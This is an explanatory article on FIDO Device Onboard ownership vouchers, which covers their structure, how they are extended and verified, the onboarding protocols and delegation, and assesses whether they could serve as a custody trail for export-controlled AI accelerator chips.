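# FIDO Device Onboard ownership vouchers as a custody trail for AI chips

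## What is an ownership voucher, and why consider it for AI chips?

FIDO Device Onboard (FDO) is an industry standard for bringing a new computing device under its buyer's control. The FIDO Alliance, a technology industry association best known for passkeys, publishes it. FDO uses an ownership voucher, a digital document kept outside the device. Each time the device changes hands, the seller adds a signed link that names the next buyer's cryptographic key. When the device reaches the organisation that will run it, the voucher holds a chain of signatures from the maker to that organisation.

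A device uses the chain to distinguish its rightful controller from an impostor. The chain is worth considering for AI accelerators, the chips and chip-carrying modules that companies use to train and run AI models, because it also looks much like a sales history. Governments that restrict exports of these chips would like a custody trail, which is a record of who held a particular chip, in what order and, if possible, where and when.

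### A device that does not know its buyer

Manufacturers build devices in bulk, often before anyone knows who will run them. A server or camera may pass through a distributor and two resellers before someone installs it at a site the manufacturer doesn't know about. When first started, the device needs passwords, software settings and the address of the system that will manage it. It also needs a basis for accepting these from one party and refusing them from everyone else. Onboarding is the process in which the device and its new controller authenticate each other and the controller takes over.

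A technician can set up each device by hand, but that is slow, and the technician then handles the secrets involved. When FDO launched, the FIDO Alliance (2021) said installation could cost a business more than the device itself. The maker can instead load the customer's settings at the factory, but it must then know the customer in advance and, as Intel points out, build a separate product variant for each combination of customer and cloud service. With FDO's "late binding", the maker ships identical devices, and the buyer can wait until first power-on to choose the managing platform.

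Under what the Alliance calls the untrusted installer model, the device takes no guidance from the person who plugs it in, who may not even know that FDO is running. Goodman (2024), a Dell engineer who chairs the FDO working group, explained why in *Leveraging FIDO Alliance cybersecurity standards in support of IR8259*, a talk for a workshop on connected devices. The talk contrasted data-centre staff, whom a company can usually trust and who have the training and tools, with the people who install equipment everywhere else.

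That contrast matters for AI chips because most accelerators go into data centres, where Goodman finds the problem mildest. An operator of a large AI cluster has less reason of its own to want FDO than a retailer with a thousand shops. Goodman's slides do extend the standard's scope to rack-mounted servers, and *FIDO Device Onboard*, the FIDO Alliance's current introduction to the standard, lists data-centre servers as a target. But if vouchers are to follow accelerators, something other than easier installation will probably have to drive their adoption.

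### From factory to first start

Five parties take part: the maker, the resellers, the operator who puts the device into service, the device, and a rendezvous server, which gives a newly started device the network address of its controller.

At the factory, the maker loads the device with a small FDO program and a device credential, which contains an identifier, a secret, a fingerprint of the voucher's first key, and instructions for finding the eventual controller. The maker also creates the voucher, which is sent as a file, separately from the device. Each seller extends the voucher for the next buyer. The operator loads the voucher into a management platform, which registers with the rendezvous server. Once someone plugs the device in, it contacts that server, receives the platform's address and connects. The device and platform then check each other, and if the checks succeed, the device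 accepts the operator's credentials and FDO goes dormant.

All the sales can take place while the device sits in its box without power. That is convenient for warehouses, but it means that the chip records nothing about its journey. It first receives the list of sales when the operator presents the voucher. The rendezvous server provides little evidence either. According to the FIDO Alliance, it gets no direct confirmation of whether a takeover succeeded, and an operator can run a rendezvous server inside a closed network, so that onboarding involves no contact with the outside world.

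The Alliance calls the last party in the chain the "owner", but notes that this party may not be the legal owner. For instance, a leasing company can own a server whose voucher ends at its customer's key. "Holder" is a safer word for whoever controls the private key that matches the last public key in the voucher.

### Signatures, hashes and certificates

Public-key cryptography gives each party a pair of matching keys, a private key it keeps secret and a public key it can share with anyone. A party can use its private key to compute a *signature* on a document. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the document has changed.

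In a voucher, each seller essentially signs the next buyer's public key. If maker A sells a device to distributor B, which sells it to reseller C, which sells it to operator D, then A signs B's public key, B signs C's, and C signs D's. Each of these signed links is called an entry, and adding one is called an extension. Someone who starts with only A's public key can verify the first entry, take B's key from it, use that key to verify the second, and continue until they reach D's key. D's key pair, whose public half is in the last entry, is called the owner key. To prove that it is D, the operator signs a fresh random number with the private half. A thief who copies the voucher file therefore cannot use it to take over the device without also stealing that private key.

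A *hash* is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a piece of data, 32 or 48 bytes long in FDO. Nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash. The device stores a hash of A's public key and uses it to check the first key in the chain. Because it doesn't need a list of customers, a device built in January can accept a buyer whose company did not exist until June.

An *HMAC* is a hash computed with a secret, so only someone who has the secret can produce or check it. During manufacture, the device computes an HMAC over the opening part of the voucher, using a secret that stays inside the device, and the maker puts the result into the voucher. At onboarding, the device recomputes the HMAC and compares the two values, which differ if someone has replaced the opening part. This protection is of limited use for a custody trail, because an inspector who has the voucher but not the running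 device cannot check the HMAC.

A *certificate* is a signed document in which some authority vouches for a public key. Every FDO device has its own lasting key pair, the device key, and a device certificate for the public half. The certificate accompanies the voucher and ties it to one particular piece of hardware, as long as the private key never leaves that hardware.

On its own, a voucher identifies the device rather well but hardly identifies the companies that buy and sell it. The FIDO Alliance describes the keys in a voucher as just public keys, without the name or location of the company behind each one, or the other keys that company may use. A voucher can show that the holder of key B passed the device to the holder of key C, but a reader must find out elsewhere who those holders were.

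### From an Intel product to version 2.0

The design is older than the FIDO Alliance's involvement. Intel launched it in autumn 2017 as a stand-alone product called Secure Device Onboard. Its specification already contained the ownership voucher and the rendezvous server, and it treated installation as a transfer of ownership. Intel released the software as open source in February 2020, according to *“Secure Device Onboard” Project Name Change Notification* by LF Edge, the Linux Foundation's umbrella organization for edge computing. Intel also offered the technology to the FIDO Alliance, which accepted it as the foundation of its own standard, according to Templeton (2023), *LF Edge Project Secure Device Onboard Becomes FIDO Device Onboard*.

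The FIDO Alliance's working group had been collecting requirements. Slides shown at the IETF, which standardises internet protocols, date the group's first in-person meeting to July 2019 and its first public review draft to December 2020, and count 45 use cases. Version 1.0 followed on 23 March 2021. The *FIDO Device Onboard Specification* (FIDO Alliance, 2021) had editors from Intel, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm and Arm, including several of the largest cloud operators. After version 1.1, the Alliance planned a version 1.2 for 2025, but the list of changes in the current edition goes directly from 1.1 to 2.0.

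That current edition, the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Device Onboard Specification* (2026), is dated 2 April 2026. In it, the Alliance acknowledges that FDO developed around the Internet of Things (sensors, cameras, industrial controllers and other connected equipment) but tells readers to understand it more broadly, as a way to bring any device under the management of any platform. An accelerator with the right hardware could fit that description.

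Two changes in version 2.0 affect custody. The Alliance reversed the order of proof, so the device now identifies itself before the operator presents the voucher. It also added delegation, which lets a company's purchasing department keep the owner key and issue certificates to local sites, which onboard devices on its behalf. This suits large companies, but the voucher need not include an entry for the site that switches the device on.

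### Who ships it

Much of the public evidence on adoption comes from vendors' own statements, which include few numbers. When the FIDO Alliance (2023) opened a certification programme for FDO that September, Dell said it had built the protocol into NativeEdge, its software for running equipment outside the data centre. Red Hat said it was working to implement the protocol for its enterprise version of Linux, ASRock Industrial committed to certifying an industrial controller, and the Vietnamese firm VinCSS reported that a range of commercial cameras use it. Intel offers its own FDO software, and Fedora's *FIDO device onboarding glossary* documents the system for users of that Linux distribution. The Alliance supplies no software itself, but there are open-source implementations in Go, Rust and C.

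None of these products is an accelerator. The closest is a Microsoft prototype, which Gerardo Diaz Cuellar presented at the Alliance's 2025 conference. FDO has typically needed a Linux image of about 400 megabytes on the device. Microsoft moved the FDO program into UEFI, the standard firmware that starts a computer, where it takes up about 4 megabytes. In a demonstration, the firmware connected to a server, fetched an operating system installer and started the system with nobody touching the machine. This makes FDO more practical for ordinary servers, but the voucher covers the server as a whole, not each chip inside it.

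The transfer of vouchers from seller to seller would matter most for custody, but it is the least finished part of the system. The FDO specification leaves the method open, and the FIDO Alliance reported in March 2026 that its working group had begun to standardise it.

### Is FDO an ISO standard?

The FIDO Alliance labels both version 1.0 and version 2.0 of FDO a "Proposed Standard", a grade within its own process. People sometimes call FDO a standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), but the documents suggest it is not. An ISO standard for FDO would most likely come from the Internet of Things committee that ISO runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In June 2026, ISO's catalogue for that committee listed work on underwater sensor networks, gas meters and digital twins, but nothing on FDO or device onboarding.

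Formal standards bodies have adopted other security technologies. ISO lists the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in which FDO devices can keep their keys, as a multi-part standard. The FIDO Alliance (2023) announced that the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, had adopted two of its specifications, but these were for logging people in and did not include FDO.

The confusion most likely comes from Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), an Intel signature scheme that FDO supported until version 2.0 removed it. In EPID, a group of devices shares one public key, while each device has its own private key. A signature proves that some member of the group made it, without revealing which. Brickell and Li reported in *Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID)* that the scheme was included in drafts of two ISO/IEC standards on anonymous signatures and authentication, numbers 20008 and 20009.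 FDO 1.0 offered EPID as one way for a device to authenticate itself, and cited those two standards beside EPID's name. A hasty reader could easily have assumed that the ISO label applied to FDO as a whole, though this is a guess.

Removing EPID helps a custody trail. A device that signs with EPID can prove that it is, for example, a genuine module of a certain model, but not which module it is. The keys in version 2.0 are unique to each device. The Alliance warns that this creates a privacy risk because observers can link one onboarding of a device to the next, but an agency trying to follow a chip would depend on that link.

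### The case for looking at AI chips

An export authority can license the first sale of a controlled accelerator, but it also wants to know where the chip went afterwards, through however many distributors, resellers and data-centre operators. An ownership voucher seems well suited to this because it is a file that gains a signature at every sale. The FIDO Alliance's guide for buyers, *Why You Should Consider the FDO Standard for Zero-Trust Device Onboarding*, credits FDO with "maintaining a secure chain of custody" during shipment and storage. In the specification, however, the Alliance limits the voucher to connecting a device with its first owner and puts every use other than onboarding out of scope. It notes that companies can change their keys from time to time to make the flow of devices harder to map, but also that a private data structure might hold the identities behind the keys,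 so that a voucher could be matched to the companies that signed it. A custody trail for AI chips would be a possible application that the Alliance left open but did not design.

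## How does a voucher record each sale?

An ownership voucher is a small file with five parts: a version number, a header, the device's HMAC over that header, the device's certificates and a list of entries. The maker fills in the first four when it prepares the device, and only the list changes on the way to the operator.

### What the maker writes

In version 2.0 of the specification, the FIDO Alliance gives the header six fields.

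| Header field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Version | The number 200, for version 2.0 |
| Identifier | A random 128-bit number for this device |
| Rendezvous instructions | How the device and its holder find a common rendezvous server |
| Description | Text giving the type of device |
| Maker's public key | The key at the head of the chain |
| Certificate hash | A hash of the device's certificates |

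The identifier is deliberately not a serial number, because a serial number stays with a device for life and someone who knows one can often guess others. The identifier isn't secret, though, and a maker may print it on the box as a bar code or put it on the bill of lading. The description gives the model so that the operator can choose the right set-up script, but it doesn't identify the individual unit. Matching a voucher to a chip's serial number therefore requires a separate table. The maker can build one at the factory, where the device may report its serial number while receiving its credentials.

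The FIDO Alliance lets a company install the FDO credentials after manufacture and away from the original factory, and that company then counts as the "maker" even if it built no part of the device. If a server builder installed the credentials on an accelerator, the voucher would begin with the server builder and omit any earlier sales.

The certificates form a chain that starts with the device certificate, followed by the certificate of the authority that signed it, and so on upwards. They sit outside the header, but the header contains their hash, so nobody can swap them without also changing the header, which the HMAC protects.

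At this point the list is empty and no company has signed the file, which is called a zero-entry voucher. A rendezvous server must refuse it because it contains no chain to verify. The maker first signs the voucher when it names the next holder.

### Adding an entry

An entry consists of four fields and a signature over them. The fields are a hash of whatever came before the entry in the voucher, a hash of the device's identifier and description, an optional block of extra data, and the next holder's public key. The hash of the identifier and description is the same in every entry of a voucher, so a reader can quickly see that an entry belongs to the device.

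Suppose a voucher has N entries, numbered from 0 to N−1 as in the specification. The current holder extends it as follows, where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end:

1. Get the next holder's public key, and check that it is of the same type as the maker's key.
2. Check that the current holder's own private key matches the last public key in the voucher. If N = 0, that is the maker's key in the header.
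3. Compute a hash of what came before. If N = 0, this is Hash(header ‖ HMAC). Otherwise it is Hash(entry N−1).
4. Compute Hash(identifier ‖ description).
5. Put the two hashes, any extra data and the next holder's public key together as the payload.
6. Sign the payload with the current holder's private key, and append payload and signature to the list as entry N.

The distributor signs the retailer's public key with its own private key. This step doesn't use the retailer's private key, so the retailer need not be online, or even know that the distributor has signed. *ASOP* (2024), which proposes a different onboarding protocol, incorrectly describes the distributor as signing with the retailer's public key.

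Version 2.0 also includes a fixed label, "FDO-OVEntry-v1", in the data that the holder signs. The owner key has other uses, such as signing messages during onboarding, and the label stops anyone from passing off a signature made for one purpose as one made for another. Some companies keep their keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without revealing the key. The label lets them set the module to sign onboarding messages for one server and transfers only for another, so an intruder who breaks into the onboarding server can't use it to sign transfers.

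The maker picks one key type and one encoding, and every key in the voucher must use them, because the device has to check every signature itself and a simple device may support only one method. A distributor that handles goods from several makers may therefore need several key pairs. The encoding rule can also make companies harder to identify. FDO allows a key to come in a certificate, which could contain a company name, but if the maker starts the chain with a bare key, later holders must use bare keys too.

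The specification is inconsistent about step 3. Its instructions for extending a voucher have the hash cover the whole preceding entry, but its description of the device's check at onboarding has the hash cover only the payload, without the signature. Intel's earlier design, described in Secure Device Onboard's *Detailed Protocol Description*, hashed only the body of the entry. Two companies that read the current text differently would reject each other's vouchers, so makers of FDO software will presumably find and settle this when they test their products together. A registry would also have to settle it, because a holder can sign the same payload twice with the elliptic-curve signatures that FDO uses and get two different valid signatures. If the hash leaves signatures out, two valid copies of the same history may not match byte for byte.

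### Checking the chain offline

Anyone who receives a voucher can test whether it is internally consistent. This needs only the file, with no network connection, no device and no secret. The FIDO Alliance sets out these checks:

1. Hash the identifier and description in the header, and compare the result with the value in every entry.
2. Verify the signature on entry 0 with the maker's public key from the header.
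3. Verify the signature on each later entry with the public key in the entry before it.
4. Recompute the hash of the header and HMAC, and of each entry, and compare it with the value in the entry that follows.

The signature over an entry will not verify if someone has replaced the buyer's key, and the hash of the identifier and description will not match if someone has pasted in an entry from another device's voucher. The list omits the useful check of hashing the certificates and comparing the result with the hash in the header. The specification requires rendezvous servers to do this, and any other reader of the file can do it just as easily.

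Passing these checks shows only that the voucher is internally consistent. A stranger can generate a few key pairs, label one as the maker's, and produce a voucher that passes every check, so the reader has to get the maker's real public key from another source. In an application note on the extra-data field, the FIDO Alliance (2023) acknowledges that a company in the supply chain cannot verify a voucher's contents by FDO's own methods without such a source. The final holder can instead onboard the device, which in effect confirms the voucher if onboarding completes. A customs officer or a distributor with a sealed box can't do this, so they need a current list of the maker's keys. Makers are expected to change those keys over time, but the specification doesn't provide for a list.

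The open-source Go library for the FIDO Alliance standard separates these checks by what the reader needs to run them. One function verifies the entries using only the voucher file. Others compare the maker's key with a stored hash, or check the device's certificates against a set of trusted authorities. Another verifies the header against the HMAC, which requires the device's secret.

### From maker to operator

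For example, an accelerator module with its own device key and voucher might go through three sales, from maker M to distributor D, from D to server builder S, and from S to data-centre operator O. Each buyer sends its public key to its seller, most conveniently with the order.

| Entry | Signer | Key that the signer passes on | What the first hash covers | What the signer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
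| 0 | M | D's public key | Header and HMAC | M's private key, D's public key |
| 1 | D | S's public key | Entry 0 | D's private key, S's public key |
| 2 | S | O's public key | Entry 1 | S's private key, O's public key |

No seller has to get keys directly from companies further back, because the voucher contains their public keys. S, for instance, never deals with M. It takes M's public key from the header and D's from entry 0, and can check both earlier steps before it pays.

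Suppose S wants to hide from O that the module came through D. If S deleted entry 1, the check would fail, because entry 0 passes the module to D's key but the next signature would be S's. S would have to persuade M to sign a new first entry passing the module to S's key.

The voucher may reach O by email before the goods arrive, and O can check it without opening the box. O can run the offline checks and compare the first key in the voucher with a key it knows is M's. To confirm that S assigned the voucher to the right key, O can sign a random number with its own private key and verify the signature with the last key in the voucher. O can also verify the device's certificates, ask the issuing authority whether it has revoked any of them, and compare the identifier in the header with the bar code on the box.

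O cannot establish that the module is in the box, since a label is easy to copy. O also cannot tell from the file who D and S are, or whether S has signed a second entry 2 for another buyer. The Go library's extension function returns a new voucher and leaves the old one unchanged, and any seller can likewise keep the shorter version it started from.

Each company also ends up with a different amount of history. O has all three entries, but M's copy stops at D, because the file travels forward with the goods and nothing in FDO sends later entries back. This is awkward for export control, because the maker is usually the easiest company for a government to contact, while the operator, possibly abroad, holds the full record.

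### Sales that leave no entry

In the example, every company signs, but FDO does not require that. According to the FIDO Alliance, a maker that knows the final recipient when it prepares the device should put that recipient's key into the voucher. If it knows only part of the route, it should use the key of the furthest party it knows. A company that receives a voucher must extend it before passing it on if the last key in the list is its own. Otherwise it forwards the file unchanged.

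So if O had placed its order before M built the module, M could have signed O's key directly. The voucher would then have a single entry, even though D and S had still bought and sold the module. The maker may also keep all its vouchers on a server and let later buyers download the ones for devices they have ordered, so the vouchers never pass through the middlemen.

The shortcut that the specification recommends is sensible for onboarding, where the device only needs to reach the right controller and every extra signature could go wrong. For custody, it means that the number of entries may not match the number of sales. An agency that wanted an entry for every buyer would have to require one and forbid the shortcut.

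### How large the record gets

The documentation for the Go library for FDO, the FIDO Alliance standard, includes a sample voucher with one entry, which is a good basis for estimating size. The sample uses SHA-384 hashes and P-384 keys, the larger of the two elliptic-curve types in FDO. It follows version 1.1, but entries have the same fields in version 2.0. Version 2.0 also adds a signing label, which takes no space because it isn't stored in the file.

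The sample voucher is 1,444 bytes long, including 814 bytes for the device's certificates and 342 for its one entry. The entry consists of two hashes (96 bytes in total), the next holder's public key (120), the signature (96) and formatting (30). A voucher of this kind with n entries is therefore about 1,102 + 342n bytes long.

A voucher with three entries, as in the example, takes up 2,128 bytes. Vouchers for a million devices would take up about 2.1 gigabytes, including about 1.03 gigabytes of entries. They would fit on a cheap memory card even in the text format that people use to email vouchers, which would bring the total to just under 3 gigabytes.

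Real entries could be larger. A certificate in place of a bare key would add a few hundred bytes, judging by the two in the sample, which are 392 and 415 bytes long. Signatures that can withstand quantum computers would add more. The FIDO Alliance warned in its application note that some of them are large, and with this in mind it lifted the 65,535-byte ceiling on the message length field in version 2.0. But even if entries grew tenfold, those for a million devices would take about 10 gigabytes, which is too little for storage to decide whether anyone builds a registry.

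A voucher can hold at most 255 entries, and every party must reject a longer one. A rendezvous server may set a lower cap so that nobody can overload it with enormous vouchers. The FIDO Alliance currently recommends a maximum of ten, the same figure as in the earlier Secure Device Onboard. Ten is more than enough for a route like M–D–S–O, but a module that passed through a dozen brokers could exceed it. Its last buyer could get around the cap by running a rendezvous server with a higher one.

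### What an entry leaves out

Unlike an ordinary invoice, a standard entry does not include a price or company name. Sellers could put such details into the extra-data field, but the specification defines no format for them.

The entries have no dates either. The hashes fix the order of the entries but not the time between them, which could be an hour or three years. M, D and S could even sign all three entries on one afternoon, months after the module reached O. The only dates in the Go library's sample voucher are in its certificates. The device certificate is valid from 17 September 2024, which roughly indicates when someone prepared the device but not when anyone sold it.

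An entry has no field for location, but Intel's earlier documentation for Secure Device Onboard suggested that a company or agency in the middle of the chain might act as a "national point of entry", signing vouchers as devices arrive in a country. This was meant to give rendezvous servers a key they could trust. An entry signed with that key would also be decent evidence that somebody had presented the voucher at that border, though it would not prove that the device was there.

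An entry also lacks the buyer's signature accepting the voucher. A seller needs only the buyer's public key, which is not secret, so it can make a voucher out to a company that never ordered the device or never received it. When a buyer passes the voucher on, its signature on the next entry partly fills this gap. D's signature on entry 1, for example, covers a hash of entry 0, so D can hardly deny having had the voucher. O, the last buyer, has signed no entry. Until O starts the module and proves that it has the matching private key, S's signature is the only evidence that the voucher went to O.

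## How does a device decide who owns it?

When operator O plugs in the accelerator module from the earlier example, the module has a hash of maker M's public key and a secret from the factory, but no record of distributor D, server builder S or O itself. With these, it can test a voucher and the party presenting it by checking whether a chain of keys leads from M to that party. It can't check whether the party paid for the module or may lawfully have it.

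### Setting up the module at the factory

The module needs its device key first, and M needs the matching device certificate, because the voucher header contains a hash of the certificates. M then connects the module to a manufacturing station, a computer that loads the FDO data. In the sample procedure that the FIDO Alliance provides, called Device Initialize, the two exchange four messages:

1. The module contacts the station and may include its serial number.
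2. The station sends the voucher header, which contains a new random identifier and M's public key.
3. The module generates a random secret, computes an HMAC over the header with it, and returns the HMAC.
4. The station confirms, and the module saves its data permanently.

The station combines the header, the HMAC and the certificates into a zero-entry voucher. M can now switch the module off and box it. What stays inside is the device credential, which has seven values:

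| Value in the device credential | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Active flag | Sets whether FDO runs when the device starts |
| Protocol version | Gives the version of FDO |
| HMAC secret | Lets the device recognise its own voucher header |
| Description | Gives the type of device |
| Identifier | Links the device to its voucher |
| Rendezvous instructions | Tell the device where to look for its holder |
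| Key hash | Fixes the key that must head the voucher |

Of the values in the credential, only the HMAC secret must stay confidential, but the device must protect the others from tampering. The device key, which the module stores alongside the credential, must also stay secret. M may generate the HMAC secret outside the module if it destroys every copy left there, but nobody can tell from the voucher whether M destroyed them.

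The HMAC is meant to reveal whether someone has reprogrammed the device since the maker created the voucher. If a thief runs the factory procedure again, the module generates a new secret, and the HMAC in the old voucher no longer matches.

The sample procedure relies on "trust on first use", meaning that the module accepts the first header it receives, from whichever station sends it. This is reasonable only if the factory is secure. The Alliance lets makers use any other method that leaves the same data in the device. For example, they can have the station and module authenticate each other, or put the credential in write-once memory so that nobody can replace it later.

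The FIDO Device Onboard documentation site still hosts security guidance for the earlier Secure Device Onboard, marked as needing an update. The guidance describes an attack in which an intruder on the factory network obtains the module's true voucher, while the station passes a different but valid voucher to the maker's sales system. The maker would then sell the module with a voucher that passes the offline checks but doesn't work, while the intruder would have the working one. The guidance recommends a dedicated station on its own network. A custody trail would depend on the same precautions, since its first record comes from this station.

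### Registering an address and asking for it

FDO handles the rest with three "transfer ownership" protocols, TO0, TO1 and TO2. The first two only help the module find O.

O runs TO0 with the rendezvous server, possibly while the module is still in transit. The server sends O a random number. O returns the number with the whole voucher, the time O is willing to wait, and the network addresses where the module can reach it. O signs the addresses and a hash of the other items with its private key. The server verifies the voucher's chain and checks O's signature with the last key in that chain. It then stores the signed addresses under the module's identifier.

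The server keeps this registration for a limited time, which the FIDO Alliance imagines as a day or two, or perhaps a week or two. O must then register again. A cloud service would typically keep renewing each device's registration until the device comes online. A registration is therefore good evidence that O controls the owner key and wants the module, but not that the module has arrived.

TO1 begins when someone gives the module power and a network connection. The module sends its identifier to the server, which replies with a random number. The module signs the number with its device key, and the server verifies the signature with the certificate in O's voucher. The server then sends the addresses that O signed. If the server has no registration for the module, the module tries the other servers in its instructions. By default, it waits between 90 and 150 seconds before starting the list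 again.

The module doesn't yet trust O. A wrong address can delay the module, but the module still checks whoever answers. The Alliance therefore also lets a maker skip the rendezvous server and give the module a fixed address or another way to find its holder, without weakening the later checks.

### What the rendezvous server knows

By the end of TO1, the server has received a full voucher, a signature from the owner key and a fresh signature from the device key. It can also record when each connection arrived and from which network address. If its operator kept all this, the log would probably be the best timestamped evidence of a module's location that FDO produces outside O's own systems. But network addresses can be misleading, and the FIDO Alliance suggests that holders change or disguise theirs for privacy.

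The server takes no part in TO2, so if the module stops requesting an address, the server's records don't show whether onboarding succeeded or someone unplugged the module. The Alliance designed it this way to make it harder for an intruder watching the server to trace devices. The Alliance also suggests short time limits so that the server doesn't have to store every transaction forever.

Operators can easily avoid leaving such a log with an outsider by running their own server in the data centre, because version 2.0 requires every device to include the local network name "rvserver.local" among the places it looks for one.

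That requirement might also help an inspector. Suppose a customs officer has a copy of the voucher and a module that nobody has onboarded yet. The officer could power up the module on an isolated network, answer it under the local name, and have it sign a random number. If the signature matches the device certificate in the voucher, the officer has the hardware that holds that device key. The officer needs no private key, and TO1 leaves the device credential unchanged. The Alliance doesn't describe this use, and a maker's connection settings could prevent it, but it would let the officer check the goods as well as the voucher.

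### Proving both sides in TO2

The module now connects to O's onboarding server. In version 2.0, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The module sends its identifier, and O replies with a random number.
2. The module signs O's number with its device key and sends a random number of its own. O verifies the signature with the device certificate in the voucher.
3. O sends the voucher's header, its HMAC, the number of entries and O's public key. It signs this message, which includes the module's random number, with its private key.
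4. The module asks for the entries one at a time and checks each as it arrives.
5. The two sides switch to an encrypted channel, through which O sends its settings and credentials.

The module makes five checks before it accepts anything from O:

| Check | What the module compares | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's key | A hash of the key in the header, with the hash in the device credential | The voucher starts from the wrong key |
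| HMAC | An HMAC that it computes over the header, with the one in the voucher | Someone changed the header or reprogrammed the module |
| Chain | Each entry's signature and hashes, with the key and data that came before | Someone altered, removed or inserted an entry |
| Owner key | The last key in the chain, with the key that signed the module's random number | The other party has the voucher but not the private key |
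| Address | The signature on the addresses from TO1, with the same owner key | Someone is interfering with the connection |

If the maker has configured the module to skip TO1, there are no signed addresses, so the module omits the last check. If any other check fails, the module ends the session, keeps its existing credential and tries again later.

A thief who has copied O's voucher file but not O's private key fails the owner-key check. Replaying O's signature from an earlier session won't help, because the module picks a new random number each time. If the thief adds an entry naming its own key, the chain check fails because the thief can't sign that entry with O's private key.

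O's check of the module is more flexible. O must verify the module's signature, but whether to trust the authority behind the device certificate is a business decision. According to the FIDO Alliance, O may even onboard a module whose certificate it doesn't trust if it takes protective measures, but it should examine the device further afterwards.

Once the encrypted channel is open, the module must send O its model and operating system, and it may also send its serial number. If it does, O can match the serial number to the voucher without the maker's table, but FDO doesn't pass the number on to anyone else.

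The module checks entries one by one so that a small device never has to hold a whole voucher in memory. It needs only the latest key and hash to check the next entry, which it can then discard. FDO doesn't require the module to keep the list of sellers, so an inspector who later takes it out of a server can't expect to read its sales history from it.

### Why the device proves itself first

In version 1.1, which Goodman described, the owner authenticated itself first. The FIDO Alliance reversed the order because it assumes that the device is usually new while the owner's service, often in the cloud, is already established, so the owner should establish trust in the device first.

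Another passage in the specification states that version 2.0 verifies the owner first, to keep attackers from overloading weak devices. The message sequence contradicts this, so the passage is probably a mistake.

The change also affects who can see the voucher. Under the old order, someone who knew O's network address and a module's identifier, perhaps read from its box, could pose as the module and receive the voucher before having to prove anything. Under the new order, O releases the voucher only after the other side has signed with the device key, so a competitor can no longer learn O's chain of suppliers this way. The drawback is that the module now reveals its permanent identity to whoever answers at O's address, before it knows whether that party is O.

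Buyers may not see the new sequence for some time. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Device Onboard Certification* covers onboarding services, devices and rendezvous servers that follow version 1.1, so certified products use the older sequence and lack delegation.

### One owner key for many sites

Delegation solves a problem for large buyers. A central purchasing office gives suppliers one public key, and every voucher comes back ending in that key. The devices then go to warehouses, and the company may not choose a site for each one until shortly before installation. It could extend each voucher to the chosen site's key, but it would have to repeat this whenever plans changed, and the voucher might arrive after the device. It could instead copy the purchasing office's private key to every site, but the FIDO Alliance considers this bad security practice.

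With delegation, each site has its own key pair, and the company uses its owner key to sign a delegate certificate for the site's public key. In TO2, the site signs the message to the module with its private key and attaches the certificate. The module follows the voucher to the owner key as usual, uses the owner key to verify the certificate, and uses the key in the certificate to verify the site's signature.

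The certificate lists what the site may do. There are separate permissions for registering with a rendezvous server, onboarding a device with new credentials, onboarding it while keeping the old ones, and onboarding it and then switching FDO off. The module must reject a site that lacks the permission it needs. A certificate can expire, and it stops working for a device if the company extends that device's voucher to another buyer.

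The certificate covers every device whose voucher ends in the same owner key, which could be a company's entire stock of accelerators. Suppose O has data centres in Oregon and Singapore, each with a delegate certificate. O can receive the module in Oregon, fly it to Singapore and start it there. The voucher will have the same three entries it would have had if the module had stayed in Oregon.

A delegate does not have to belong to O. The Alliance designed the feature for sites within one organisation, but the module checks only signatures and permissions, so O could sign a certificate for another company's key. O can also authorise an intermediary to issue certificates to further sites. A company could therefore take control of a module without appearing in its voucher. The company's certificate would identify it better than a voucher entry does, because FDO requires each delegate certificate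 to have a unique name. However, the certificate stays outside the voucher, and nobody has to file a copy.

A maker can configure devices not to support delegation, and a custody scheme might require that for accelerators. Onboarding each module would then require the owner key itself. But this wouldn't show where the module was, because the owner could use one onboarding server in Oregon to take control of modules in Singapore over the internet. Even before version 2.0, a company could move devices between its own sites without adding an entry to the voucher.

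### Who can confirm that the module arrived?

Onboarding confirms delivery to O, but FDO produces no receipt that others can check. M, D and S get no message when O takes control. At the end of TO2, O usually gives the module new credentials by replacing the identifier and the key hash.

That leaves O's own records, which are of limited use to an outsider. The module uses the encrypted channel to report that onboarding is complete, and both sides have the session keys for that channel. O can be sure that the message came from the module, but an inspector can't, because O could have produced the same message itself.

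The module's signature at the start of TO2 is better evidence. Anyone with the device certificate can verify it, and O can't forge it without the device key. If O kept the signed message, it could later show that the module had answered O's server. But the module signs before the takeover, so the signature doesn't prove that onboarding finished. It also has no reliable date, since O picked the random number and could have picked it at any time.

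A registry could establish the approximate date by sending O a fresh random number for the module to sign and requiring the signed message back within minutes. The module would need no new cryptography, but O's onboarding software would have to accept the registry's number and return the signature. Even then, the registry would know only that the device key was reachable through O's server at that time, not whether the module was in O's data centre or on another continent.

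## What happens to the record after activation, resale and repair?

When operator O finishes onboarding the module, the voucher that came through D and S stops working. O can make a replacement, but it starts with O's own new key and has no entries, so it leaves out the sales from M to D, D to S and S to O. Each voucher normally covers only the period up to the next onboarding. A custody trail for the module's whole life would have to join several vouchers, and the FIDO Alliance deliberately made that harder.

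### What onboarding replaces

Near the end of TO2, O sends the module new values over the encrypted channel.

| Item | After a normal onboarding |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A new random number from O |
| Rendezvous instructions | New instructions from O |
| Key hash | The hash of a new key of O's |
| HMAC over the voucher header | A new value, which the module computes |
| Description of the device type | Unchanged |
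| Device key and device certificate | Unchanged |

The module applies these changes only if onboarding succeeds, and afterwards it has no memory of its earlier identifier.

The replacement voucher starts with a different owner key from the one that ends the old voucher. The FIDO Alliance has the owner change keys so that nobody can match the two vouchers by their keys. It is concerned that an attacker who can follow a device from one network to another may learn what the device does and where it is vulnerable.

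O uses O2 to sign the message that contains the new values. The message includes the new identifier and O2's public half, but neither the old identifier nor O1. So even if O kept a copy, the copy wouldn't prove that the holder of O1 had chosen O2.

It is less clear whether the module also replaces its HMAC secret. According to the specification, the module creates a new one, but in the Go library *go-fdo* (2025), the secret stays the same. The difference would matter for an archive, because only a module that still had its old secret could in principle recompute the HMAC over an archived header and confirm that the header had once been its own. However, FDO has no message for requesting this.

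O builds the replacement voucher from the new values, the new HMAC and the old device certificates. This voucher has no signed entries, so it is weak evidence by itself. Anyone with a copy of the device certificates could write one that an outsider couldn't distinguish from the real one.

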